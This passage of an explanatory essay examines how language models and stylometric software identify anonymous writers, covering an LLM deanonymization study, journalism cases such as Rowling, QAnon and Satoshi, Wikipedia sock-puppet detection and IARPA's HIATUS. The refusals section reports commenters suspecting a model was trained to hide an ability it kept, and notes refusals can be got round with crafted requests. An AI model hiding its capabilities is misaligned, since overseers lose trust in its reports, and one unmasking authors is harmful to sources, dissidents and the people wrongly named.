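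Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, compared with 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. It named the author of 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words and 14% of those shorter than 500. Better-known authors may have written more of the long stories, so length may not explain the whole difference.

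More reasoning improved Fable 5.2's accuracy most on the Reddit accounts it rated slightly familiar, from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On the most familiar accounts, the model scored about 90% at every setting. A searcher who pays for more computing can therefore identify a wider group of people, and better models will probably widen it too.

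### How much a confident answer is worth

A searcher with one anonymous text cannot look up the right answer, so it matters whether the model's stated confidence reflects its accuracy. On the public texts (the stories, papers, Reddit comments and journal reviews), Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Its stated confidence was much too low. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and the Google and OpenAI models were right just over half the time. DeepSeek stated a confidence of at least 25% for most of its answers, and about 7% of those were correct.

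At a stated confidence of 25% or more, Fable 5.2 has a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22%, with roughly 100 wrong names among some 775. Iyyer's team concludes that someone who relies on the strongest model's confident answers will be right almost every time, which is true at higher levels of confidence but too generous at 25%. The team adds that wrong names with a stated confidence of 80% or more made up only 0.3% of answers. That is a share of all answers, including the many that the model was unsure about, so it is not the chance that a very confident answer is wrong.

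Precision also depends on who wrote the texts. These samples contained many established researchers, published authors and active Reddit users. In a collection with a tenth as many recognisable writers, correct confident answers would fall to about 2% of texts. If wrong ones stayed at 3%, precision would drop from 87% to about 39%. The rate of wrong answers might also fall, because a model should be less confident about writers whose work was not in its training data, but the researchers did not report confidence separately for unfamiliar writers. The 87% also excludes the ICML reviews, where a wrong accusation is easiest to imagine.

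Getting the same answer repeatedly is only a limited check on whether it is right. The team gave Fable 5.2 the Reddit comments five times. It returned the same username every time for 404 comments, and that username was right for 310 of them (77%) and wrong for the other 94.

The model's stated reasons are also a weak check on its answers. Piper thought many of them were nonsense. In one, Claude linked her to a film by claiming that people in a movement she belongs to famously love it, which she doubts. In the larger study, a web search supported about 96% of the checkable factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews, but a true fact about a researcher may not be what led the model to the name.

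### Naming an account is not linking two accounts

When Fable 5.2 names the username behind a Reddit comment, it gives information that Reddit already prints above the comment. The result matters because it shows that the model can recognise a person's writing in a text it has never seen. The study did not test whether the model would recognise the same person behind a second account.

The researchers scored an answer as correct only if it named the account that had posted the comment. If someone had opened a new account for one long comment and the model had named their main account, the answer would have been useful to a harasser, but the researchers would have had to count it as an error because they had no way to know which users had second accounts.

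The test was also easier for the model than the nurse's case would be, because it compared comments with an account's earlier activity in the same subreddit, where people return to the same subjects. A model that had read nine years of lugger52's posts would have to recognise the nurse on a different topic, as it did for Piper but failed to do for Werdmüller's fiction. The researchers also removed comments containing sensitive disclosures, so posts like greyheron's were probably not in the sample.

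The ICML reviews come closer to real unmasking, because they were secret and the model connected them to legal names through a different kind of writing. But reviewers write about the subject they publish on, in a field whose papers are free to read online. The nurse has published nothing under her legal name, so a model working from memory can't connect her accounts to it. At most, it could connect greyheron to lugger52, and somebody would still have to find out who lugger52 is. Searching the web, which the study ruled out, would make that easier.

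### Imitation

A model that can recognise a writer can sometimes imitate that writer. Iyyer's team gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, with no samples of their writing, and had it write two comments in the style of each. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the fake comments.

| How well Opus 5.5 knew the account | Accounts | Named as the author of at least one fake |
|---|---|---|
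| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Identified, but not rated familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Rated familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged all the fakes, so it may have been recognising its own version of each user's style, and the results do not show that the fakes would fool people or even a different model. The experiment is still a reason to distrust a match as evidence of misconduct. If a model attributes an abusive message to a well-known forum member, that member may have written it, or an enemy may have had a model write it in the member's style. The people easiest to frame this way are those whose writing the model has learned best, and their matches would otherwise deserve the most trust.

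An investigator could first check whether a machine wrote the message. Elsewhere in the study, the strongest models detected machine-written text about as well as specialist software did. The researchers did not test this on the imitations, and a forger who edited the fake by hand would make it harder to detect.

### Refusals

The companies that run these models could have them decline to name anyone, but even the two models in the study that refused most often through the API, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so on fewer than 2% of texts. Another possible defence, having a model rewrite the text first, lowered accuracy but did not prevent identification.

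Fable 5.2 refused far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, than through the API. It gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. The gap remained in a separate comparison where the team replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and turned off its tools, so the cause is unclear. When the model explained a refusal, it usually cited the risk of naming the wrong person, and less often privacy.

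An earlier change between versions showed how hard such behaviour is to interpret from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Stevens repeated his experiment and reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the new version refused far more often and, when it did guess, never named him. Some commenters thought that Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had, and one had noticed answers that came suspiciously close to the right person before the model gave up. Others thought the ability had declined along with some of the model's other skills. A writer whom several versions had recognised got one success and one failure from Opus 4.8. The later results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 show that any loss was temporary.

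The same commenters disagreed about whether refusals would protect anyone. One argued that a government hunting the author of a dissident pamphlet could get around them with a cleverly worded request. Another replied that even a small inconvenience could save people, because many officials would not bother. A third pointed out that an official who got an answer would have no easy way to check it. A long request designed to overcome a refusal may push the model towards the wrong name without the official knowing, whereas an engineer who talks a model into explaining how to build a drone can see whether it flies.

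## Journalists: unmasking authors and protecting sources

A journalist who suspects someone of writing under another name can call and ask. The *Sunday Times* of London did this in 2013 to settle the best-known case of a newsroom using stylometry.

### J. K. Rowling and "Robert Galbraith"

In July 2013 the Sunday Times received an anonymous tip on Twitter that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, supposedly a former military policeman. The tip was plausible because Rowling and Galbraith had the same agent and editor, the book was very accomplished for a first novel, and its descriptions of women's clothes were surprisingly good for a former soldier.

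The reporter, Cal Flyn, asked two academics to compare the prose. One was Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, who explained his method in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013). He compared *The Cuckoo's Calling* with one novel by Rowling and one each by three female British crime writers, Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He cut the book into 11 sections and used four kinds of evidence to measure which of the four novels each section most resembled.

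| What the software compared | Sections closest to Rowling | To McDermid | To James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| The 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling's writing was the closest match in 22 of the 44 comparisons. The four-character sequences, which Juola considered a very accurate measure, pointed to McDermid. But he put more weight on consistency, and Rowling was the only one of the four who came first or second on every test.

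*How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo's Calling*, an essay in *Scientific American*, estimates how surprising that result was. A writer unconnected to the book would have an even chance of placing in the top two on any one test, and so one chance in 16 of doing it on all four. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but they are not quite, because someone who often writes "of the" will get similar scores on common words, word pairs and character sequences.

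The one-in-16 chance of a wrong author passing all four tests is persuasive only because of the tip. Suppose the tip and the shared agent had already made it an even bet that Rowling was the author, and that the real author would always pass. Her passing then raises the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/16), or 94%. If overlap between the tests makes that chance one in four, the probability is 80%. Without the tip, if Rowling were just one of 10,000 novelists who might have written the book, about 625 of them would pass by luck, and the same test results would put the probability that she was the author below 0.2%.

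Juola said he had shown only that Rowling was the most likely author of the four on his closed list, and that an imitator could have produced the same result. The *Sunday Times* took his findings to Rowling's agent, and within a day Rowling confirmed through a spokesman that she had written the book.

Juola thought whistleblowers were still safe, because nobody could check every possible author, and that the person who had really violated Rowling's privacy was the tipster. A reader's comment under Juola's first account gives Rowling's explanation of the leak, which was that a partner at her law firm had told his wife's best friend, who tweeted it. Juola's reassurance to whistleblowers has held up less well. Iyyer's team showed in 2026 that one text can now be enough for a model to name someone who has published a lot online, without a list of candidates or a tip. Kelsey Piper found the same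 with her own drafts.

### "Lodestar" and the White House hunt

On 5 September 2018 the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by an unnamed "senior administration official" who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside his government. The piece was only 965 words long (WBUR, 2019), so an unusual word stood out. Some readers pointed to "lodestar", which the vice president often used in speeches. Vice reported that others noticed "malign behavior", a favourite expression of the secretary of state. Both men denied writing the piece, according to *Lodestar* (Sharman, 2018).

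In the Associated Press article *Word Sleuths Pore Over NYT Op-Ed For Clues*, specialists said that words such as "I", "of" and "but" would be better evidence of authorship than "lodestar", which might be a red herring. A writer can easily plant a rare word as a false clue because readers are likely to notice it.

In November 2019 the same author published a book, *A Warning*, which gave investigators far more text. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, began his own search. Political Wire's *Peter Navarro Hunts for 'Anonymous'* (2020) quotes a *Daily Beast* source who said Navarro was partly analyzing the author's language and phrases, which he meant to check against a list of suspects. Navarro gave a written report to the White House counsel, according to Mediaite's *'My Peter'*.

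The search for Anonymous settled on a deputy national security adviser. Paul Sperry (2020), writing for the news site RealClearInvestigations, reported that investigators working mainly from the National Security Council had used forensic linguistics and believed that writing samples alone were enough to show she was the author. They would not share the details of their analysis, so he made his own comparison. He found that she and Anonymous both wrote "curry favor", "clear-eyed", "potentate" and "albeit", were fond of "lament", and had used "sextant".

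Sperry had named the wrong person. On 28 October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that he had written both the article and the book, and the *Times* and his publisher confirmed it. RealClearInvestigations added a note about this to Sperry's article.

Sperry's list is weak evidence because other officials' writing might have produced a similar one, and his article compares Anonymous with only one official. A 260-page book and the collected works of someone who has published several books contain thousands of different words, so some of the rarer ones are bound to appear in both. The official's many publications also made coincidences easier to find. Sperry conceded that some of the shared traits were common among people who write about foreign policy. To learn how unusual the matches were, he would have needed to count the same words in other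 officials' writing, as Juola did with other novelists.

The White House had already moved her to the Energy Department in February 2020, a transfer that Colvin (2020), in *Amid 'Anonymous' fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned*, linked to the hunt for the author. RealClearInvestigations (2020) reported that the rumours had begun in January and that its sources also cited circumstantial evidence, so it is unclear how much the style analysis itself harmed her. Axios' *First look* (2020) reported her statement that she was not Anonymous and did not know who was.

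Her denial could do little to clear her, because Anonymous had promised to deny authorship too if named. The author's literary agents then broke their policy of neither confirming nor denying any theory and cleared her, citing "truly bizarre circumstances" in a statement that the *South China Morning Post* quoted. Navarro went on insisting it was her even after the book's publishers had denied it, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. Clearing an innocent suspect can also put the source at risk, because once an agent has done it for one person, silence about the next starts to look like confirmation.

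### Two teams and the author of the Q posts

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of thousands of messages signed "Q", which first appeared on the message board 4chan in October 2017 and later moved to 8chan. Many followers believed that Q was a senior official with secret access. In February 2022 the *New York Times* reported that two teams had analysed the style of the posts, and that both had concluded that an early promoter of the posts played the lead role in writing them at first and a man who helped run 8chan took over around the start of 2018. Both men deny writing as Q. The *Star-Advertiser* reprinted the report as *Who is behind QAnon?*

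One team, from the Swiss company OrphAnalytics, compared Q's posts with texts by six people whom journalists had already linked to the posts, and published its results in *QAnon* (2021). The software reduced each text to the 26 letters and the space, then counted every three-character sequence in blocks of about 5,000 characters. Each block became a point in a space with 19,683 dimensions, one for each possible sequence (27³). The team averaged each suspect's points and measured how far Q's blocks lay from each average.

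The other team, Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, tested 13 people, including Donald Trump and members of his family. They also counted three-character sequences, but trained a classifier to separate each candidate's writing from everyone else's. They then applied it to overlapping 1,000-word stretches of Q's posts, each starting 200 words after the last, to see whose writing each stretch most resembled. This let them detect a change of author that a single test of the whole collection would have hidden.

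Both teams found that the later posts were much closer to the 8chan man's writing than to anyone else's. OrphAnalytics thought several people had probably collaborated on the early posts, and allowed that the author might not be among its six suspects. Cafiero and Camps compared the early posts with two collections of texts. The early promoter was the closest match by a wide margin in the larger collection, but his lead disappeared in the smaller one, which left out a book he had written. They had a reason to trust the larger collection, since without the book his most distinctive features were mostly swear words and racist insults. Still, neither paper supports the claim of a "lead role" as firmly as the newspaper's report did.

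The software was 98% accurate when Cafiero and Camps tested it on the 13 candidates' own writing. Those samples were ordinary tweets, articles and posts, whereas Q wrote in short, cryptic questions, a style none of the candidates used under their own names. The true author was also always among the candidates in those tests, so they can't show what the software would do with the work of a fourteenth writer. Cafiero and Camps acknowledged this, writing that their results held "if" the author was among the candidates.

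Some candidates had left little text to compare. The newspaper reported at least 12,000 words from each, but Cafiero and Camps had only six 1,000-word samples for two of them, and OrphAnalytics lists 11,989 characters (about 2,000 words) for one of its suspects.

Gerald McMenamin, a forensic linguist, doubted that software could identify an individual behind Q's assumed voice. David Hoover, an expert on authorship at New York University, found the work "quite persuasive". Juola said he would accept the finding, and gave particular weight to the agreement between two independent analyses. But the analyses were not fully independent. The teams had been in touch since the Swiss company's preliminary study, they shared text samples, and both relied on three-character sequences, so a quirk in the texts could have misled them both.

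The early promoter did not dispute the resemblance but said that Q's posts had changed how he and others wrote. Linguists thought this implausible, and the teams pointed out that they had included his tweets from the first days of Q. The 8chan man briefly seemed to admit to being Q in a 2021 HBO documentary, then laughed and took it back. An analyst who studied photographs that Q posted concluded that the original pictures all came from one camera, and took this as a sign of a single author. This finding, which Cafiero and Camps mention, complicates the theory of a handover.

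The scientists hoped that naming the authors would weaken QAnon's hold on its followers. But followers who already distrust newspapers have no obvious reason to believe a count of three-letter sequences, and they could believe the two men's denials instead.

### The 2026 search for Bitcoin's inventor

In April 2026 the *Times* again used writing style as evidence, in a 12,000-word article about Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. In *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*, Carreyrou and Freedman (2026) named a British cryptographer, who denies being Nakamoto.

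John Carreyrou first went to Cafiero, who had already tried and failed to identify Satoshi for someone else's book. Cafiero compared the paper that introduced Bitcoin with academic papers by 12 suspects. Carreyrou's suspect was the closest match, barely ahead of a second candidate, but others pulled ahead when Cafiero changed how the program measured the distance between texts. Cafiero called both results inconclusive.

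Carreyrou explained the mismatch by arguing that Satoshi had probably disguised his style, and he found a 1998 message in which his suspect discussed how to do that. But if a mismatch counts as evidence of disguise, no comparison of style can clear anyone. He reasoned similarly about emails the suspect had produced that Satoshi sent him in 2008, concluding that the suspect could have written them to himself.

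He and his colleague Dylan Freedman then designed their own tests. They collected the archives of three mailing lists where people had discussed cryptography and digital cash, and narrowed more than 34,000 posters to the 620 who had posted at least ten times and mentioned digital money. Of these, the suspect had used the most of Satoshi's words that have no synonyms (521), though a few others were close behind. Next, they used an AI model to find 325 hyphenation mistakes in Satoshi's writing. The suspect had made 67 of the same mistakes, and the next closest person had made 38.

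The hyphens are the best evidence in the article, and 67 against 38 is a large gap. However, Carreyrou had noticed that the two men misused hyphens in the same way *before* he and Freedman built the test, so it partly re-measured the coincidence that had prompted it. His rarer clues have the same problem. He reported, for instance, that only one person on the lists had both hyphenated "proof-of-work" as a noun and mentioned an obscure Russian currency. But he had gathered more than 100 words and phrases that struck him in Satoshi's writing, which make about 5,000 pairs, and a talkative member of a small community may well be the only person who fits some of them. Other clues ruled out few people. Putting two spaces between sentences, which the article offers as a sign of Satoshi's age, excluded only 58 of the 620.

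A fairer check would fix the rules in advance, apply them to list members known to have posted under two names, and measure how often the top match was right.

According to Cryptopolitan, the suspect objected that he had written so much that he was more likely to produce false matches. That is reasonable, and it also applies to the official in the White House hunt. Carreyrou and Freedman could partly answer the objection, because the people close behind the suspect on shared words had posted far more than he had.

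Roberts (2026), in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto*, attributed the identification to confirmation bias. He argued that the suspect's politics and his part in the Cypherpunk movement, which promoted cryptography as a defence against government surveillance, were typical of the early Bitcoin crowd. He favoured a different suspect, partly because that man's initials are Satoshi Nakamoto's in reverse, which is weaker evidence than anything in the *Times*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had no opinion on who Satoshi was, and wrote that the *Times* article "is convincing, but it's written to be convincing."

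### When the source is the one being hunted

Journalists also promise their sources anonymity, which the same methods threaten. The style of a leaked memo usually doesn't expose the source, because it points to the memo's author, whom the employer already knows. The greater risk comes from what sources write themselves, such as a covering note, a description of what happened, or a long quotation that ends up in print. Short messages reveal less. When a reader suggested analysing the tweet that exposed Rowling, Juola replied that tweets contain too little text.

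How much a longer text reveals about its author depends on who analyzes it. Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* by asking GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to list possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The table shows how often the real author was on the list.

| Where the model found the names | List of 20 | List of 50 | List of 100 |
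|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and its own knowledge | 1.2% | 9.8% | 21.1% |
| A prepared database | 78.1% | 89.5% | 93.1% |

The database held other articles by a large pool of known authors. Someone with only a search engine therefore had almost no chance of identifying a writer, at least with that model, while someone who had already collected samples from the likely writers could usually get the right name onto a short list.

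An employer looking for a leaker is in the second position. It knows who had access to the information and has years of their work emails and reports, written under their own names. As in the Galbraith case, there are few candidates and plenty of text, but the employer's list of candidates will often be complete. Newer models also do better when given a list of candidates, as Iyyer's team found with the conference reviewers.

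The White House search for Anonymous is the clearest reported case of investigators using writing style to look for an insider, and they named the wrong person. The reports rest on unnamed sources, and the investigators never published their analysis. Investigators can usually seek better evidence than writing style. In July 2026 the White House chief of staff asked staff for their phones in a leak investigation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Susie Wiles intimidates leakers, press as White House chief of staff* (2026). A phone may hold the messages themselves, so press-freedom groups have mostly advised sources about devices, accounts and the hidden data in files.

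That advice is still the right place to start, but it doesn't address writing style. A reporter can paraphrase a source instead of quoting at length, and can avoid sending the source's own words to the organisation for comment. Editing also helps a little, because it mixes the editor's habits into the text. Zhang and Zhang's software shows writers which features could identify them, such as specialised terms or unusual sentence structure, so they can change those by hand. A source can still be identified by facts that only a few people knew, which even a careful paraphrase can preserve.

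Reporters who publish without a byline for their own safety are easier to identify from their writing than most of their sources are. They have usually published a great deal under their own names, and an investigator could compare that work with the unsigned articles.

### Deciding whether to publish a name

An editor who has a likely name for a pseudonymous author has to weigh what the public would gain from publishing it, how strong the proof is, and what will happen to the person named if it is wrong. A newspaper makes this decision alone, whereas someone who wants a website to identify a pseudonymous user normally needs a court order.

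The case for naming Q was strong on the first point. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 followed QAnon, and its appeal depended on the belief that Q was a high-ranking official. The public gained much less from learning that Robert Galbraith was J.K. Rowling, though the proof was conclusive in the end. Rowling lost the chance to get feedback without expectations, which she had wanted.

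Bitcoin's inventor, known as Satoshi, is an intermediate case. Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, quotes the technology writer Om Malik, who objects to an "unmasking impulse" in recent attempts to identify Satoshi and the street artist Banksy. "Banksy and Satoshi weren't hiding wrongdoing. They were hiding themselves," Malik wrote. He thinks anonymity is part of what each of them made, so exposing them damages the work as well as the person. The argument is weaker for Satoshi, who is thought to own about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth $118 billion in mid-2025. A sudden sale could crash the market. The man the *Times* named was also about to run a publicly traded company that buys bitcoin, and its investors would want to know if he had such a large holding. Roberts, who sympathises with Malik, admits that swindlers have often used Satoshi's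 example as an excuse to hide their own names.

The same fortune endangers anyone wrongly identified as Satoshi. In 2014 *Newsweek* identified the wrong man, a 64-year-old living near Los Angeles. In 2024 an HBO documentary named a Canadian developer, who went into hiding after credible threats, according to Unchained. He later produced photographs of himself skiing and caving at times when Satoshi was posting online. An editor who worries only about being wrong can overlook that a correct identification would expose the real Satoshi to the same criminals.

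High public interest does not justify weaker proof, because the stakes for the person named rise with the importance of the story. Being wrongly called the founder of a violent movement is much worse than being wrongly called a crime novelist. But requiring a confession would protect anyone willing to lie, and Q's author has every reason to lie. Journalists can instead treat a style match as a lead and look for other kinds of evidence, such as account records, witnesses or payments. For Satoshi, control of the private keys to the earliest coins would be decisive proof, but only Satoshi can choose to demonstrate it.

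The *Times* has both protected an anonymous writer and named suspected ones. In 2018 it promised anonymity to the writer of an op-ed. The next morning, CJR's *Why did The New York Times grant anonymity to the op-ed writer?* (2018) listed the question of whether the opinion editors had considered giving the piece to the paper's reporters, whose job would have been to find out who wrote it. In 2022 the *Times* printed the full names of both QAnon suspects. Cafiero and Camps, whose analysis it was reporting, gave only first names and initials so that their paper would not affect internet searches for the suspects.

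## Wikipedia, investigators and governments: who matches accounts by writing, and for what

Wikipedia's volunteers decide every day whether two usernames belong to the same person, and they seldom need the person's legal name. By contrast, a newspaper that names a pseudonymous author usually does so once, after weeks of checking.

### Sock puppets on Wikipedia

A sock puppet is an extra account that someone uses to deceive. On Wikipedia, a person might open several to fake agreement in a dispute over an article, or to keep editing after administrators block their first account. In September 2020, the English Wikipedia listed 162,423 such accounts in 18,491 groups, according to Wikimedia (2020), whose researchers were designing software to help find more.

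A small group of trusted volunteers called CheckUsers investigate these cases. They can see an editor's IP address, which shows the network they are using, and details of their browser and device. Ladsgroup, a CheckUser on the Persian Wikipedia who also volunteers to build tools for the others, writes in *Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future* (2022) that CheckUsers "will know where you live", and perhaps where you study or work. Because the data is so revealing, Wikipedia's CheckUser policy allows a check only when some evidence already suggests abuse.

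That evidence used to come from administrators who had read enough of a persistent offender's edits to recognise the next account. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) proposed training software on old cases to do this without IP addresses or an administrator's expertise. Wikipedia can limit who sees IP addresses, but its edits are public, so anyone could use a method that needs only the edits.

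Ladsgroup describes a language tool that several Wikipedias were using by 2022 to compare how accounts write in discussions. It draws plots for an investigator to judge instead of giving a single score, and its developer lets only the CheckUsers of each wiki use it. Ladsgroup illustrates it with two Persian accounts that belonged to one person and two that did not. These examples show what the plots look like, but not how often they mislead.

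A match in writing can be tested against connection data. If two accounts write alike and also connect from the same IP address with the same browser, coincidence is much less likely, because the two kinds of evidence are nearly independent. Neither is conclusive, though. Students at one university may share a network, and an experienced offender will connect through a service that hides the address. A check that finds nothing therefore does not clear the account, and the policy does not consider a check improper because it found nothing.

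### Which evidence exposes which accounts

Some people have good reasons to keep a second Wikipedia account secret, such as editors who have been harassed over an article. Wikimedia's researchers did not want their software to find these people. They also thought earlier studies had made detection look too easy by testing on samples in which half the accounts were sock puppets. On Wikipedia nearly all accounts are legitimate, so the same model would produce many more false matches than true ones.

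They therefore planned a tool that would take one suspect account and list similar ones, with reasons, for a CheckUser to examine. They considered comparing the words that people add and remove, but the prototype, SimilarEditors, used only public records of which pages an account had edited and details such as the time of day it usually edited.

One analysis tested how often shared page edits connect sock puppet accounts, using 996 known groups with accounts active in 2020. In 588 groups (59%), an investigator could start from any account and reach all the others by following pages that two accounts had both edited. In 399 (40%), at least one account had no such connection. The 59% is probably too high for sock puppets in general, because editing the same page is one of the things that gets them caught. The analysis also did not count how many innocent editors share pages, which could be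 thousands on a popular article.

But comparing page records is less likely than comparing language to expose people with a legitimate second account. Wikimedia advises these people to keep that account away from the articles and subjects they edit with the first, and software that compares pages will rarely link the accounts of anyone who does. A language tool could still link them, because the person has changed subject but kept the same habits of phrasing, as the nurse did when she opened greyheron. The more a tool relies on style, the less it can distinguish honest users who keep their accounts apart from cheats who do the same.

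By July 2023, the foundation had paused deployment of SimilarEditors. Restricting who can use the language tool does not prevent others from doing similar analysis, because anyone may download Wikipedia's complete edit history. Ladsgroup explains that the licence and privacy policy allow such analysis, so Wikipedia cannot forbid it. A wiki's community can only decide what its own officials do, for example by prohibiting blocks based on language analysis or refusing to accept it as grounds for an IP check.

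Ladsgroup's main worry was that an oppressive government or a large company might compare Wikipedia edits with social media posts. A reader replied that people with a grudge were more dangerous, and described an editor whom a partisan website had exposed and harassed over an article about the 2020 Delhi riots. The reader did not say how the site had identified the editor, so the case is evidence that Wikipedia editors have enemies who will unmask them, but not that those enemies use stylometry.

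### What Reddit discloses about ban evasion

Reddit faces a similar problem, since forum moderators ban people who then return under new names. It offers moderators an optional filter that holds back posts from accounts it suspects of evading a ban. Reddit says only in general terms that it uses signals about how people connect to the site and information they have given it. That would cover network addresses, devices and email addresses. Reddit's description does not mention writing style.

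Reddit has a reason to be vague about the signals its filter uses, since a full list would help evaders avoid detection. But a user whom the filter has wrongly linked to a banned stranger can't tell what went wrong. On Wikipedia, other editors can see the accusation and much of the evidence, though not the IP addresses.

A site that holds connection records has little need to rely mainly on stylometry. The network that Khan and colleagues built to detect ban evasion made too many false matches to be used for automatic bans. Outsiders and volunteer moderators, who can't see connection records, have much more to gain from comparing writing.

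### Linking escort adverts

A sex trafficker may advertise several victims under different names, so police try to connect the adverts before they can find the person behind them. They usually look for a shared phone number or email address. But in a collection of 513,705 adverts from Backpage, an American classified-advertising site that the US government later seized, only 202,439 (39%) had a phone number.

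Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *IDTraffickers*, tested whether writing could link adverts by the same vendor, using adverts from 41 American cities between December 2015 and April 2016. To get known answers, they grouped adverts that shared phone numbers and treated each group as one "vendor". They dropped adverts without a number and vendors with fewer than five adverts, which left 87,595 adverts by 5,244 vendors. They masked the phone numbers, email addresses, ages, dates and links, and trained neural networks to recognise each vendor.

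Their preferred network, DeCLUTR, scored 0.87 out of 1 at naming the right vendor, on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts every vendor equally. They also used the networks for search, ranking the training adverts by similarity to an advert they had held back. The last column of the table shows R-precision, which for a vendor with 20 adverts in the collection is the share of the first 20 results that belong to that vendor.

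| Network | Closest advert was by the same vendor | R-precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wegmann's style network, as downloaded | 4% | 0.02 |
| DeCLUTR, as downloaded | 32% | 0.16 |
| Wegmann's style network, trained on the adverts | 96% | 0.86 |
| DeCLUTR, trained on the adverts | 97% | 0.89 |

The jump after training suggests that a general style model may work poorly on an unusual kind of text. In these adverts, nearly half of the units the software counted were punctuation, emojis, spaces and stray characters, compared with about a tenth in Reddit conversations.

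The high scores don't show how the method would work in an investigation, for two reasons. First, the networks were trained on other adverts by the same vendors. Police most need to connect vendors no one has identified, and Saxena and colleagues left tests on unseen data for later. Second, every advert in the test had contained a phone number, although the method is meant for adverts that have none. Masking hid the digits but left the punctuation around them. In one correct match, the network relied on the vendor's habit of putting "@" and "/" in front of the digits, a clue that is missing from adverts without a number.

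The labels are also uncertain, because a vendor with two unconnected phones counts as two vendors. The network confused two vendors who both typed long rows of question marks and advertised Japanese services. Saxena and colleagues suggested that the two might be the same vendor, but conceded that they couldn't check. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a longer work that includes the study, reports the same scores and explanation of the errors.

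Similar research links sellers' accounts on darknet markets, which are sites for illegal goods reached through anonymising software. Saxena and colleagues list four such studies between 2018 and 2023. The reasoning is the same as in Doppelgänger Finder, since sellers open several accounts and leave similar text on each. But a darknet account that sells stolen cards is itself evidence of a crime, whereas an escort advert usually isn't evidence of trafficking.

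### The people in the adverts

The labels in IDTraffickers record which adverts share a phone number, not which involve trafficking, and Saxena and colleagues do not claim that all the adverts do. The software can therefore find a group of connected adverts, but it can't distinguish a trafficker from an agency, friends who share a phone for safety, or one woman who advertises every week.

The rule for excluding small vendors shows how easily these are confused. The team required at least five adverts per vendor because earlier research had found that the average vendor had four to six victims. But one person can post several adverts, so a woman working alone who posted five times in five months would still be included.

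Linking accounts in itself harms sex workers who have chosen the work. Selling sex is illegal in most of the United States, and a worker may use different names in different cities to keep clients, landlords or relatives from connecting the names. Matching her accounts could expose her whole working history to anyone who has the software, or tie her to a trafficking investigation if the match is wrong.

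Saxena and colleagues planned to release the data only to researchers who signed confidentiality and data-protection agreements, and they urged police to treat matches as leads and not as evidence for prosecution. However, they left names and locations in the adverts because the software meant to remove them made too many mistakes. They considered the remaining risk small, partly because escorts often use pseudonyms, but that is a weak defence for a dataset built to link the pseudonyms one person uses. Their stronger argument is that the benefit could be large, since many victims have no control over their adverts and no way to ask for help.

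### HIATUS: one programme, both sides

Since late 2022 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded research into both identifying authors by their writing and hiding their identities. The programme is called HIATUS, for Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the agency wants to find who is behind covert propaganda, illegal activity and foreign espionage, and to protect people whose writing would put them in danger if a hostile government traced it.

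Six lead contractors, including the defence company Raytheon BBN and the University of Pennsylvania, compete to build attribution systems, which find texts by the same author in a large collection, and privacy systems, which rewrite texts so that attribution systems fail. Testers score the systems by running each team's against its opponents' on documents the teams have not seen. The programme's manager, Timothy McKinnon, expected the competition to "quickly drive development on both sides". One of the three testing organisations is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helped to build LUAR.

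The programme supplied the two cross-genre test sets on which Agarwal and colleagues got large gains from reranking a shortlist. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) describes how the organisers paired web documents with documents written for the study by people who each contributed in several of five genres. Every search starts from a document written for the study. The typical document has 581 words in one test set and 206 in the other, far below the 4,500 words per author at which Doppelgänger Finder levelled off. This is a stricter test than splitting one Reddit account in two. Researchers can also check the matches reliably without exposing anyone's secret account, but people writing for a study have no reason to disguise their writing.

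Defense One (2022) quotes McKinnon naming countering disinformation and human trafficking as uses. IARPA's later summary, *HIATUS* (2024), adds "identifying counterintelligence risks". That phrase would normally mean foreign spies and their recruits, but it could also cover an employee who leaks to a newspaper, and the same software would work for either.

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025), which HIATUS helped to fund, calls the technology dual-use and warns that it could remove the anonymity of people at risk or help "political agents" pursue individuals.

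Funding both sides does not by itself protect both groups equally. In 2024 IARPA was looking for early ways to pass the technology to government partners, and its summary mentions no way for a dissident or a source to get the privacy tools. An agency that owns both systems would also know which rewritten texts its attribution software could still trace. Outsiders benefit mainly through the published papers, which help both sides. According to *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), the official test data is available to the contractors' teams through a private portal.

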